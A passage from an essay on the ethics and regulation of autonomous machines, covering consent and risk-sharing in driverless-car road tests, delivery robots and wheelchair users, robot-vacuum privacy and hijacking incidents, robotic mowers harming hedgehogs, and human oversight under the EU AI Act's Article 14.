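The second principle is that a test must not take away protection people already have. Medical researchers may not withhold an established treatment to try a new one unless the evidence suggests the new one is at least as good. Uber broke this principle when it switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking before the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. Under the medical rule, a company could replace such a system only if it first had evidence suggesting the replacement was at least as good.

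The third is the reporting of harm. Drug companies must report serious adverse reactions, and Millar and Heppner suggest two uses for similar reports about cars. An industry standard could require a test to stop when harms exceed an agreed threshold, and public data on a system's "side effects" could help people give informed consent.

Millar and Heppner do not call for randomised trials of robots or onerous testing of every product before release, and they do not claim that software is equivalent to a drug in every application. They leave open whether the principles should be good practice, industry standards or law.

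Millar and Heppner's consent principle is the hardest of their three to apply to a street. They count pedestrians and cyclists among the test subjects, but their example of the four steps is a Facebook experiment that altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. Facebook could have shown each user a message with a button to decline, but Millar and Heppner don't explain how a pedestrian could opt out of a passing car. The other two principles would have helped Herzberg more than a consent form, and they are easier to apply because a company can leave the emergency brakes on and report its crashes without asking anybody's permission.

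### Whether a company's road test is research

Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mutual Benefit* that a road test fits the definition of research in the Common Rule, the main American regulation on human subjects, because it is a systematic investigation meant to produce general knowledge. This answers the objection that a road test is product development, to which research ethics doesn't apply. The rule covers federally funded research, so it doesn't bind most companies, but Goedicke and colleagues use it as a statement of widely accepted ethics. They also accept that testing on streets is necessary. One Google car met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom, which no plausible simulation would have included.

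In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) asks whether any difference between companies and universities would justify weaker rules for companies. Company tests can be just as harmful and happen in the same places. Both kinds of researcher may want to make money, solve a social problem or satisfy their curiosity. Mollen is less sure about their professional roles, but adds that unequal rules let a university leave the awkward part of a study to a company. This is a good case for equal rules, though Mollen admits that equality could also mean relaxing the rules for universities.

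It is harder to say when the experiment ends. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) treats introducing a new technology into society as an experiment. On that view, Waymo's paid service could still be an experiment. The European Commission's expert group on automated vehicles gives a practical answer by applying its safety requirement to each new model or update. A fleet could then stop being experimental until a major update changed how it drove.

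### Human drivers don't ask either

Human drivers endanger strangers without asking, and hardly anyone thinks they need permission. If a pedestrian cannot veto a tired teenager driving an old car, it is hard to see why she should be able to veto a machine that crashes less. This is a serious problem for the strong consent requirement. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that a rule of actual consent would let anyone forbid others to drive in their town or stop their neighbours from heating with coal, and the result would be a society of stalemates.

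Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, starts from a right not to have others put one at risk, and asks what can override it. He argues that a greater benefit to somebody else is not enough, because that would let a company endanger one person to enrich another. He also thinks it is too strict to require that each risk benefit the person endangered, since a stranger's drive across Stockholm doesn't benefit the people it puts at risk. He therefore looks at the whole system, in which everybody may drive, and each person accepts some danger and gets to travel. People can also exchange different risks, as when two people live near different factories and each uses the goods made near the other. But a system could benefit everyone and still leave one class with most of the danger and few of the rewards. His final rule is that nobody should face a risk unless it belongs to an equitable social system of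 risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

Someone who objects to driverless cars could point out that they break this reciprocity, because two drivers endanger each other but a pedestrian cannot endanger a software company. Human driving isn't fully reciprocal either, since children and adults who have never held a licence don't endanger drivers much. If the lack of reciprocity were decisive, it would count against human driving too. Hansson's rule instead requires that non-drivers get a fair share of the benefits, such as safer crossings or a cheap ride to hospital.

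A better reply is that people know roughly how dangerous human drivers are, but not how dangerous a new system is. Hansson adds that experts who give exact probabilities can be wrong, and that for everyone else the chance of such an error may be the largest part of the risk. A learner driver is an unknown risk too, but she drives only one car, usually with an instructor beside her, while a software fault can affect a whole fleet. This reply is strong when a company has no driving record, but much weaker for Waymo, which has completed 271 million driverless miles.

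The objector might also ask who profits from the risk. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and looks for ethically problematic combinations. A taxi passenger bears some risk but chose the ride and benefits from it. A cyclist may bear risk without either benefiting or deciding. The same is true of a cyclist beside a delivery van whose human driver works for a profitable company, so profit alone doesn't distinguish the driverless car. The objection about profit is stronger during testing, when, as Goedicke and colleagues say, the public bears the risk while the company gets most of the benefit, in the form of knowledge that it keeps.

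So the comparison with human drivers shows that we can't reasonably demand everybody's individual consent, but a company still has to explain why the people its cars endanger should accept the risk.

### When the total falls and cyclists lose

Suppose human drivers seriously injure 100 people a year in a city, and the city is choosing between two versions of a driverless fleet that would replace them. The figures are invented.

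| Serious injuries a year | Human drivers | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 60 | 25 | 32 |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 15 | 17 |
| Cyclists | 15 | 20 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 63 |

Version A passes cyclists closely to avoid braking hard in front of the cars behind. Version B slows down and gives cyclists more room, which leads to a few more rear-end collisions. If the city has 20,000 cyclists, version A raises the average cyclist's yearly risk from 0.75 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

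Ordinary risk analysis would choose version A because it has the lowest total. In Hansson's example of where this reasoning can lead, gas is leaking in a factory and only one man can repair the leak. If he goes in, he has a 90% chance of dying. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying, or ten expected deaths. Sending him in minimises expected deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be so unfair to him.

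The cyclists' extra risk is tiny compared with the repairman's. If version A were the only alternative to human drivers, it would be odd to reject it for the cyclists' sake when it would mean 40 fewer injuries a year. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that a low tolerance for driverless crashes may delay systems that would substantially reduce risk. If the city did use version A, it should still protect cyclists in some other way, perhaps with separate lanes.

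But version B is available, and it leaves no group worse off than today. The European Commission's expert group would require something like version B, because the group holds that no category of road user should be at more risk than with conventional driving. Version B results in three more injuries a year than version A. This seems acceptable, since the people in cars are still much safer than before and the cyclists were already the more vulnerable group. But the rule can't protect every individual. Somebody who lives beside the depot may meet far more cars than before, and if the categories are narrow enough, almost any change makes one of them worse off.

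Waymo's cars have injured far fewer cyclists than human drivers would have, so its record gives no sign of version A, but version A is still possible for other systems. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) finds that a car's path planning can put more of the risk on weaker road users. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that a car's risk calculations should consider how vulnerable people are and whether they consented.

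*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares planners that count only the car's own risk, only other people's, or everyone's. The same encounter can be riskier from one perspective than another, for instance when the car can clearly see a pedestrian who cannot tell what it will do. In simulations, counting everyone's risk lowered the total risk and changed how it was distributed. The car drove assertively when others could perceive it well and held back when its plans were hard to predict. This approach may sometimes avoid a trade-off between lowering total risk and distributing it fairly, but real pedestrians are harder to understand than simulated ones.

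### What can stand in for individual consent

Medicine has faced a similar problem, because paramedics cannot ask an unconscious patient to join a trial of a new device. American rules allow such research without presuming that everyone agrees. An ethics board reviews each study, and the researchers must consult representatives of the community and publish the results. Goedicke and colleagues propose this as a model for driverless cars, with public authorities approving the tests. The authorities need the companies' data to do this properly.

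The available substitutes each supply only part of consent, whose elements are information, understanding, competence and freedom to refuse.

| Substitute | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by elected officials | A competent decision, and a refusal the public can make together | Any refusal for the outvoted, and often public understanding |
| Local permit | The same, closer to the people on those streets | A voice for visitors and commuters |
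| Public notice | Information | Understanding, and refusal unless there is another route |
| Compensation | None of the four, though it makes the exchange fairer | All four |
| Published incident data | Information, mostly after the event | Understanding, unless somebody explains the data, and refusal |
| Power to halt | A way for the public to withdraw its agreement | Information, and protection for those already hurt |

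Approval by elected officials is worth more if they find out what people want. For *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 2,000 people in Britain and held two workshops about a self-driving bus. People broadly agreed that the bus should not take risks to save time or money, and that it should protect all road users equally. They disagreed about whether it should always obey traffic rules. Workshop participants strongly suggested that it must, while survey respondents wanted it to break a rule if that would prevent an injury. An official could have claimed public support for either policy by choosing which group to ask.

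Local permits give more say to the people who meet the cars most often, but a higher authority may overrule local decisions. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour, over the objections of city officials. Many residents who had written to the commission wanted more say in such decisions.

A sign saying that driverless cars operate in an area is the cheapest substitute for consent, but one of the weakest. *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials* reports that patients and doctors tend to accept simpler forms of consent in medical studies when the risk is low and opting out is easy. Merely notifying people raises concerns about understanding, voluntariness and trust. A street sign gives notice without an easy way to opt out, so it should only supplement the other measures.

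Compensation can mean paying the injured or giving something back to everyone who bears the risk. Goedicke and colleagues prefer the second, and would require companies to share data on crashes, near-crashes and times when the automated system disengaged. Other companies could then learn about a dangerous junction without endangering more people there. This is better than a small payment to each resident, though it does little for a cyclist whom a test has already injured.

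A regulator's power to halt a service comes closest to giving these people a right of refusal, but somebody usually gets hurt before the regulator uses it. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. The department said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at first and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. A regulator that depends on a company's own account of a crash may not know when to use its power.

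Millar and Heppner's idea of a threshold would make a halt more predictable, but the threshold is hard to set. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. Suppose a regulator halts any new fleet that has eight or more such crashes in its first million miles. A fleet as safe as human drivers would reach eight by bad luck about 4% of the time, and one twice as dangerous would reach it only about half the time. A threshold of six would catch about three quarters of fleets that dangerous, but it would also halt nearly one in five that were as safe as human drivers. For a company with no record, the lower threshold is probably better, because wrongly halting a safe fleet delays the company by some months, while failing to halt a dangerous one may kill a stranger.

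People also need protection before there are any data. The European Commission's expert group suggests limiting test vehicles to a defined area and putting a safety driver on board to protect road users who don't know about the test. Companies would have to show that these measures work.

### Whether people can tell that nobody is driving

A person can't agree or object to a driverless car without knowing that it is one. In *Ghost Driver* (2015), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues tested whether people on Stanford University's campus would notice that a car appeared to have no driver. They hid the driver in a car-seat costume made of wire mesh and papier-mâché. The driver could see out and hold the bottom of the steering wheel. The car had imitation sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car".

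The researchers filmed 67 people meeting the car at a crossing or a traffic circle, and interviewed 30 of them. Twenty-four of the 30 had noticed that there was no driver, and 26 thought the car was driving itself. At least two people must therefore have inferred this from something else, presumably the stickers or sensors. Fewer would probably have thought so if the car had been unmarked.

Most people crossed normally. Only two of the 67 clearly avoided walking in front of the car, both on a day when the driver made it start forward again after stopping. They looked for a driver first, to find out what was going on. Another person said they would have reacted very negatively to a human who drove like that, but forgave the car because it was an interesting concept. Rothenbücher and colleagues conclude that designers may not need special signals to replace eye contact. Their evidence is limited,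 because the encounters were novel and slow and took place on a Silicon Valley campus, where people may be unusually fond of new technology.

The study itself raised a problem of consent, because the researchers filmed everybody without telling them and afterwards explained the deception only to people who stopped to talk. Stanford's research office had approved the procedure. A company testing a car on the same street would not have needed such approval.

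Signals matter more when somebody is sitting in the driver's seat. A pedestrian who sees a man reading behind the wheel of a level 3 car may think he is about to run her over. In 2023, California and Nevada allowed Mercedes-Benz to fit turquoise lights that show when its level 3 system is driving. Such lights are useful and hard to misread once people know the colour. A display that shows a pedestrian the car will stop is riskier, because it may be wrong or meant for somebody else. In a 2022 simulator study, *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah and colleagues found that people learned to rely on such a display, and some stepped out when it wrongly showed that the car would yield.

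Knowing that a car is driverless could also make people bolder. Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, discusses a prediction that pedestrians will feel less vulnerable around such cars and take more risks. *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) raises the concern that people will take advantage of cars that always give way. But TRL, a British transport research organisation, reported that pedestrians gave way to small autonomous vehicles in a lane they shared beside the Thames. The pedestrians spread across the lane when no vehicle was near and kept to one side when one passed. Vehicles can therefore take space from pedestrians without injuring anyone.

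### Delivery robots on the pavement

A delivery robot on the pavement is slower and lighter than a car, and most people can step around it, but someone in a wheelchair often can't. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when a robot made by Starship stopped on the dropped kerb she needed, leaving her in the road as the lights changed. The university paused its trial of the robots. In September 2025 a video from West Hollywood showed a Serve Robotics robot getting in the way of a man on a mobility scooter until the two collided.

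These individual incidents don't show how often such conflicts happen, but they do show that an average can hide who bears the burden. A thousand people might step around a robot without noticing it before it traps the next person. In 2020 Pennsylvania passed a law allowing delivery robots of up to 550 pounds (250 kilograms) to travel on pavements at up to 12 miles per hour. A robot that heavy and fast could injure people as well as block them.

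Toronto's council banned the robots from pavements in December 2021, after disabled residents and the city's accessibility committee had objected. The ban gave the people with most to lose a real say, but it also stopped deliveries that some disabled people might have wanted. A city that allows the robots could have wheelchair users test them first, forbid the robots to wait on dropped kerbs, and require them to back away from anyone who cannot get past.

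## Robot vacuum cleaners and other machines meant to run unwatched

A robot vacuum cleaner often works in an empty flat, which is a large part of why people own one. Nobody is then there to see it and complain about it, as people can with a delivery robot.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner takes an hour to clean a flat and runs three times a week. Its owner could do the same job with an ordinary one in 20 minutes. An owner who had to supervise the robot would spend three hours a week watching it to avoid one hour of housework.

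Robot vacuum cleaners are a counterexample to the strong command requirement, under which a human must be able to intervene whenever an autonomous vehicle is moving. Applying the requirement to them would remove the reason for buying one and prevent little harm beyond some damaged phone cables. Many of these robots can be stopped from a phone app, but this does little to answer the objection, because an owner who is in a meeting and can't see the flat doesn't know when to press the button.

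The weak requirement is still met, because the owner decides whether, when and where the robot runs. An owner who schedules it for ten on weekday mornings has exercised command over it, even if they then forget about it until the evening.

A defender of the strong requirement might reply that nobody had vacuum cleaners in mind. That is probably true, but then the requirement applies only to machines that are dangerous enough, and its defender has to explain how to tell which ones those are. The example of the vacuum cleaner shows only that unsupervised movement isn't wrong in itself, and a driverless truck may still need supervision to be safe.

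### The simplest case in a paper on certification

In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) ask how regulators could certify machines that act without human supervision. The robot vacuum cleaner is the simplest of their seven case studies.

One approach to machines meant to run unwatched divides their software into three layers. The *reactions* layer handles sensing and movement, such as turning away from a chair leg. The *rules* layer governs behaviour in normal situations. The *principles* layer is for unusual situations, in which the machine may have to work out whether to break a rule.

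A robot vacuum cleaner needs only a few rules. It follows its schedule unless somebody asks it to stop or it detects a reason to wait, such as a dinner party. It limits its speed, changes direction at obstacles, stays within its boundary and stops if it detects a fault. It needs almost nothing in the principles layer, because a robot that jams or overheats can switch itself off. People don't have to watch it clean, but they do have to set it up, empty the dustbin, look after the brushes and rescue it when it gets stuck or runs out of power.

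According to Fisher and colleagues, switching off could do harm only if somebody tripped over the stationary robot. They exclude this risk by assuming that people at home can perceive and avoid the robot. The assumption is reasonable for most adults most of the time, but it doesn't hold for a crawling baby, a blind guest who hasn't been told about the robot, or anyone asleep. In 2015 a South Korean woman napping on her floor had to call the emergency services after her robot vacuum cleaner sucked in her hair. The sensible remedy is to choose a time to run the robot when nobody is lying on the floor.

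Switching off is a much worse response for a self-driving car, one of the paper's higher-risk cases, because a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway may kill somebody. Fisher and colleagues therefore expect fully autonomous cars to need a real principles layer. They suggest that a car should avoid harming people where possible, move safely to an approved parking area if it has a problem, and slow down when the risk of a collision seems high or when it has little confidence in its sensor readings. These principles are harder to test than a rule about chair legs because they apply in situations nobody listed in advance.

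Fisher and colleagues expect both the vacuum cleaner and the car to run with little or no human help eventually, but they rate the potential harm from the vacuum cleaner as "none" and from the car as "high". The strong requirement depends only on how much a machine does by itself, not on how much harm it can do.

The rating of "none" is too generous, though, because a machine too light to hurt anybody can still carry a camera into the bathroom. Fisher and colleagues define harm as negative outcomes for individuals or society, which includes more than injuries. They also mention concern about companies that wanted to use floor plans and operating hours from home devices for marketing.

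### Pictures from inside the home

In December 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba had ended up on social media. iRobot had collected photographs and videos in the homes of volunteers and employees, and shared them with companies that hire people to label the objects in each picture, to train the robot's software to recognise them. In one project in 2020, workers in Venezuela posted at least 15 of the images in online groups where they discussed their work. One showed a child, and another a woman on the toilet.

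iRobot replied that no customer's data was involved and that everyone in the tests had signed a consent agreement. Nearly a dozen testers then came forward to dispute what they had agreed to, as told in MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023).

The testers were competent adults and free to refuse, since refusing would have lost them only a gift card worth between $30 and $120. The weak point in their consent was how well informed it was. The main agreement, of about 1,300 words, allowed iRobot to use video and images for machine learning but did not state that other people would look at them. iRobot said that tests involving labelling had specific terms. Some testers admitted they had only skimmed the documents. One, who worked in IT for a bank, had understood that people would label his videos and thought the company had disclosed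 this responsibly, but he pointed out that he was not an average user. He also objected that the controls were loose enough for a contractor to export the images.

The agreement failed more seriously to protect people who hadn't signed it. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a group that campaigns against surveillance, told the magazine that it left one person to consent for everybody in the home. iRobot encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive from the rooms where the robot worked, "including children". A parent can keep children out of those rooms for an hour, but hardly several times a week for months. A visitor who used the bathroom would have had even less protection, unless they noticed the robot's sticker warning that it was recording.

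Supervision would not have helped, because somebody watching the robot constantly would have seen it pass the bathroom door but could not have seen who opened the picture afterwards. The decisions that could have helped came earlier, when iRobot designed the data collection and the tester agreed to host it. A manufacturer can process images inside the robot, leave the camera off until the owner turns it on, and delete pictures that contain people. An owner can tell guests about the camera and keep the robot on its dock while they are there.

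### Strangers at the controls

An owner can also lose command of a connected robot to somebody else. In May 2024 Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard odd noises from his Ecovacs vacuum cleaner and saw in the app that a stranger was using its camera and remote control. He reset the password, but the robot soon started moving again and shouting racist abuse where one of his children could hear it, Futurism reports. He moved it to the garage. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports that another Ecovacs robot chased a dog around a house in Los Angeles on the same day while hackers shouted through its speaker, and that one in El Paso shouted slurs five days later until its owners unplugged it.

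Resetting the password failed, but unplugging the robot and shutting it away both worked. This is a good argument for a physical off switch that software cannot override. Such a switch doesn't help an owner who doesn't know that anyone is watching, and several flaws found since then would have allowed secret spying on a far larger scale.

In February 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his DJI robot vacuum communicated with the company's servers, so that he could steer it with a games controller. He found that the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 robots in 24 countries (Fortune, 2026). He could have watched live video, listened through the microphones and drawn floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported the flaw, and DJI has reportedly fixed it (Semafor, *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers*, 2026).

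A flaw in Shark's robot vacuum cleaners may have affected many more homes. Each robot held a digital certificate that identified it to Shark's cloud service, but a certificate copied from one robot could also be used to send commands to others in the same region. A researcher reported the flaw in March 2026, and Shark had still not fixed it in mid-July, when *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) described how it exposed cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. Watching one region for a day, the researcher saw about 674,000 robots reply in a way associated with the vulnerable feature, though he took control only of a second robot that he had bought himself. Shark fixed the flaw on 20 July, and *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports no public evidence that criminals used it.

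Shark fixed the flaw on its own servers, so owners had nothing to install. This was convenient, but it also shows how much control the manufacturer has over a connected robot. For four months, owners' only sure protection was to disconnect the robot or stop using it, and those who hadn't heard of the flaw had no reason to do either.

Heavier machines can put people's physical safety at risk as well as their privacy. A robotic mower made by Yarbo weighs about 200 pounds (91 kilograms). Security researcher Andreas Makris, operating one from nearly 6,000 miles away, demonstrated a flaw in it by driving it onto the chest of Sean Hollister, a reporter who had agreed to lie in its path (Futurism's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man*). Hollister was unharmed. Every Yarbo robot had the same built-in master password, so access to one in effect gave access to them all (Malwarebytes'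 *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners*, 2026). Makris plotted more than 11,000 of them on a live map, according to TechRadar.

Of these cases, only the Ecovacs hijackings are known to have been malicious. The rest show what an attacker could have done. In October 2026 Azdoufal found another flaw, which left some 68,000 Energize Lab robots open to remote takeover and exposed 13 million recorded conversations (TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026)). A public database launched that December lists 255 known weaknesses specific to robots. An attacker could exploit 167 of them over a network without a login or any action by the owner, and only 127 had a confirmed fix, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. The database contains only disclosed flaws, so these figures don't show how many household robots are vulnerable.

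The weak command requirement therefore can't be met without secure software, because an owner who sets the schedule isn't in command if a stranger can decide when the robot runs and where it goes. A fault shared by a whole fleet, like the one that left driverless taxis blocking streets in San Francisco, can also do harm through home robots that are almost harmless individually.

### Robotic lawnmowers and hedgehogs

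Fisher and colleagues put robot lawnmowers in the same class of simple machines as robot vacuum cleaners, and assume that people near either one can see it and keep away. This assumption doesn't account for hedgehogs, which also use gardens, mostly at night, when some owners like to run the mower.

In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) investigated whether rumours of mowers killing hedgehogs were true. They collected 70 hedgehogs that had died at Danish rescue centres and tested 18 models of mower on them. Each mower drove at four hedgehogs of different sizes, each placed in three positions, for a total of 216 tests. The mower usually started three metres away so that it would reach full speed with its blades turning.

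No mower detected a hedgehog without touching it, not even those with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. None detected hedgehogs under 200 grams at all, though some passed over them without leaving a mark because the animals were lower than the blades. Many mowers nudged larger hedgehogs and turned away. Others drove over them, though a safety sensor sometimes stopped the blades in time. In the remaining cases, the injuries ranged from small punctures to severed legs and, once, a partial decapitation. Some models consistently did no damage.

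In 2023 the team ran a second round with 19 models, this time using hedgehogs of 250 to 600 grams in six positions. In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) report that one mower turned away before contact but did not when they repeated the test. They suspect it had detected the camera behind the hedgehog. The newer models generally did less harm, though some still caused injuries.

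The two studies differ on whether technical features make a mower safer. The first found significantly less damage from mowers with pivoting blades, skid plates and front-wheel drive. The second, which looked for such effects only in the 2023 tests, found no good evidence that any technical feature mattered. Its analysis allowed for differences between models, whereas the first treated every test as independent even though each mower was tested 12 times. But only two of the 19 mowers in 2023 had fixed blades, so the second study could easily have missed a benefit from pivoting ones. Buyers therefore can't use either study to pick a safer mower by a simple feature.

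The tests used dead hedgehogs, which can't run away, so they may overstate the danger to live ones. In *Facing Danger*, Rasmussen and colleagues report that live hedgehogs confronted with a disarmed robotic mower tended either to run or to stay and face it. The most common posture was standing with the snout tucked inwards, which may work against a badger but leaves the animal in the path of the blades.

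Rasmussen and colleagues propose a standard test with dummy hedgehogs of two sizes and 60 trials for each size. A mower would fail if it injured a dummy even once. The test would catch the worst mowers but not all dangerous ones. A mower that injures one small hedgehog in 20 has about a 5% chance (0.95^60) of passing the 60 trials with the smaller dummy. One that injures one in 100 would pass them more than half the time. A hedgehog may meet several mowers many times in its life, so even a small risk per encounter can add up.

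Until mowers improve, owners are advised to run them only in daylight and to check the lawn first. The check takes a minute or two, and the owner is free for the rest of the hour. This is a good example of command without supervision, because the owner removes most of the danger by choosing when the mower runs.

### Five questions for deciding how much oversight a machine needs

These cases suggest a rough scale of oversight, based on five questions:

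- How much energy does the machine carry?
- Who is exposed to it?
- Can they get away?
- Can the harm be undone?
- Could a human act in time to prevent it?

A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed. For a 3.5-kilogram vacuum cleaner moving at 0.3 metres per second, that is 0.5 × 3.5 × 0.3², or about 0.16 joules. The table also gives the height from which the machine would have to fall to reach the same speed, and the time it takes to cover ten metres.

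| Machine | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy | Equivalent fall | Time to cover 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | 3.5 kg | 0.3 m/s | 0.16 J | 5 mm | 33 s |
| Delivery robot | 35 kg | 6 km/h | 49 J | 14 cm | 6 s |
| Car | 2 tonnes | 50 km/h | 193 kJ | 10 m | 0.7 s |
| Truck | 36 tonnes | 100 km/h | 13.9 MJ | 39 m | 0.4 s |

The car carries about 1.2 million times as much kinetic energy as the vacuum cleaner, and the truck carries 72 times as much as the car. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, halving the car's speed would cut its energy by three quarters. A company that keeps its first driverless cars below 25 km/h therefore makes them much safer, regardless of who is watching them.

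Kinetic energy is only a first guide to a machine's danger. A small mower moves with about as little energy as a vacuum cleaner, but its danger comes from its blades, which the calculation leaves out. The calculation also leaves out cameras. A vacuum cleaner with an insecure camera does well on energy, but people can't avoid a camera they haven't noticed, and nobody can recall its pictures once they have spread. The other questions cover such cases, and a bad answer to one of them should count for more than a good average.

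The second question, about who is exposed, should cover everyone a shared fault could affect. For a Shark vacuum cleaner, that meant far more people than the family in one flat. It also matters whether those people chose the machine. An owner may accept some risk to themselves, but has less right to accept it for a neighbour's toddler who crawls through the hedge.

The first four questions are about how much protection people need, and the last is about whether a person watching the machine could provide it. Human supervision is most practical for slow machines, which need it least. If a pedestrian steps out ten metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car reaches that point in 0.7 seconds, but drivers take 2.72 seconds on average to take over. Somebody supervising a delivery robot would have six seconds over the same distance, and somebody watching a robot vacuum cleaner would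 have even longer.

That is awkward for the strong requirement, but people can still be useful around fast machines. Some harm from a driverless taxi develops slowly, as when it blocks an ambulance or heads towards a flooded street, and a remote worker may have several minutes to deal with it. A safety driver who is already watching can also brake sooner than one who is reading a book. The fifth question therefore needs a separate answer for each kind of harm.

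| Machine | Who is exposed | Can they get away? | Can the harm be undone? | Could a human act in time? | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner without a camera | Household and guests | Nearly always | Nearly always | Yes, but there is little to prevent | The owner sets the times and rooms |
| Vacuum cleaner with an online camera | Anyone the camera can see | Only if they know about it | Not once images spread | Not by watching the robot | The same, plus independent security tests and a camera that starts switched off |
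| Robotic lawnmower | Household, neighbours' children, pets, wildlife | Not always | Not a deep cut | Only if already watching | Daytime running, a check of the lawn, a safety test before sale |
| Delivery robot | Anyone on the pavement | Most people, but not every wheelchair user | Usually | Often | A local permit and remote staff who can stop it |
| Driverless taxi | Anyone on the road | Often not | Not a death or serious injury | Rarely in a collision, often in a blockage | Extensive testing, a permit, remote staff and the power to halt the fleet |
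| Driverless truck | The same, and several people at once | Often not | The same | The same | The same, with stricter tests and a limited choice of roads at first |

Filling in the table requires judgement, and a company assessing its own product will be tempted to be lenient. Two honest people could disagree about whether a delivery robot needs somebody on call at all hours, but they would be arguing about wheelchairs and stopping times rather than whether machines should be autonomous. The table describes machines with an established record. The case for a trained person on board is much stronger for a taxi or truck still in testing.

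### Less oversight in exchange for more testing

The less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more extensive testing and the stricter governance it requires, according to the ethics guidelines of the EU expert group that defined "human in command", as quoted by the law firm Kramer Levin. Governance here means measures such as permits, incident reports and a named person responsible for the system.

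The guidelines apply the rule only when all other things are equal. Otherwise, it would require more testing for a vacuum cleaner, which usually has no supervisor, than for a car with level 2 driver assistance, which has one. The rule can be used to compare a driverless taxi with the same taxi carrying a safety driver. A company that removes the driver has to replace what the driver contributed, and should have evidence that it has done so before the first driverless car sets off. Fisher and colleagues think that formal methods of checking a vacuum cleaner's software are often not worth the effort. That is fair for the wheels and brushes, but not for the camera and its internet connection.

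Driverless trains can run safely even where a failure could kill many people. Fisher and colleagues rate the potential harm from these trains as "very high", yet when they wrote, an automated underground line in Nuremberg had run for more than a decade without an accident, with over 99% of its trains on time. Driverless trains usually run on tracks separated from the public by barriers. Outside assessors check railway equipment against detailed standards, and engineers use mathematical proof for the most critical functions, such as signalling and braking.

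A city street has no such barriers, so a taxi company can't copy the whole arrangement. It can confine its cars to roads it has tested, but pedestrians will still step out between parked vans. If trains had to look out for obstacles themselves, Fisher and colleagues point out, even railway engineers couldn't try out millions of different situations on the track. The less a company can control the surroundings, the more its case depends on its cars' driving record and on a regulator who can stop the service if that record turns bad.

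### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a company must design any AI system classed as high-risk so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The company can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both.

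The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or override its output, and halt it safely. The Act also limits these requirements to what is appropriate and proportionate. A person who can halt a slow machine from a control room might satisfy the article without watching it all day, but a fast or unpredictable machine might need closer attention.

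Under the expert group's rule, a company can make up for less oversight with more testing. Article 14 is stricter in this respect. The Act requires testing and cybersecurity of high-risk systems in separate articles, so a company that tests thoroughly still has to provide for oversight. Proportionality can reduce the amount of oversight required but can't eliminate it. Article 14 is still much closer to the weak command requirement than to the strong one, because it requires that people *can* oversee the system, not that someone does so at every moment of its operation.

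An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner would normally be exempt from these duties. A household product generally counts as high-risk only if the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and EU law also requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. Most vacuum cleaners don't need such an assessment.

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars and trucks either. The EU already had a system for approving motor vehicles, and the Act leaves AI safety components in vehicles to that system. It amends the vehicle laws so that when the European Commission writes new technical rules for these components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight in Article 14. The Commission doesn't have to copy them. It could decide, for example, that a driverless taxi has enough oversight if it can stop safely and has a remote worker,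 and require nobody on board.

One odd result of this boundary is that Article 14 could apply to software that controls a city's traffic lights but not to driverless cars, because the Act lists AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic as high-risk in its own right. For driverless cars, the binding rules on who must be able to intervene come from vehicle approval law and from national laws such as Germany's, which provides for a technical supervisor.
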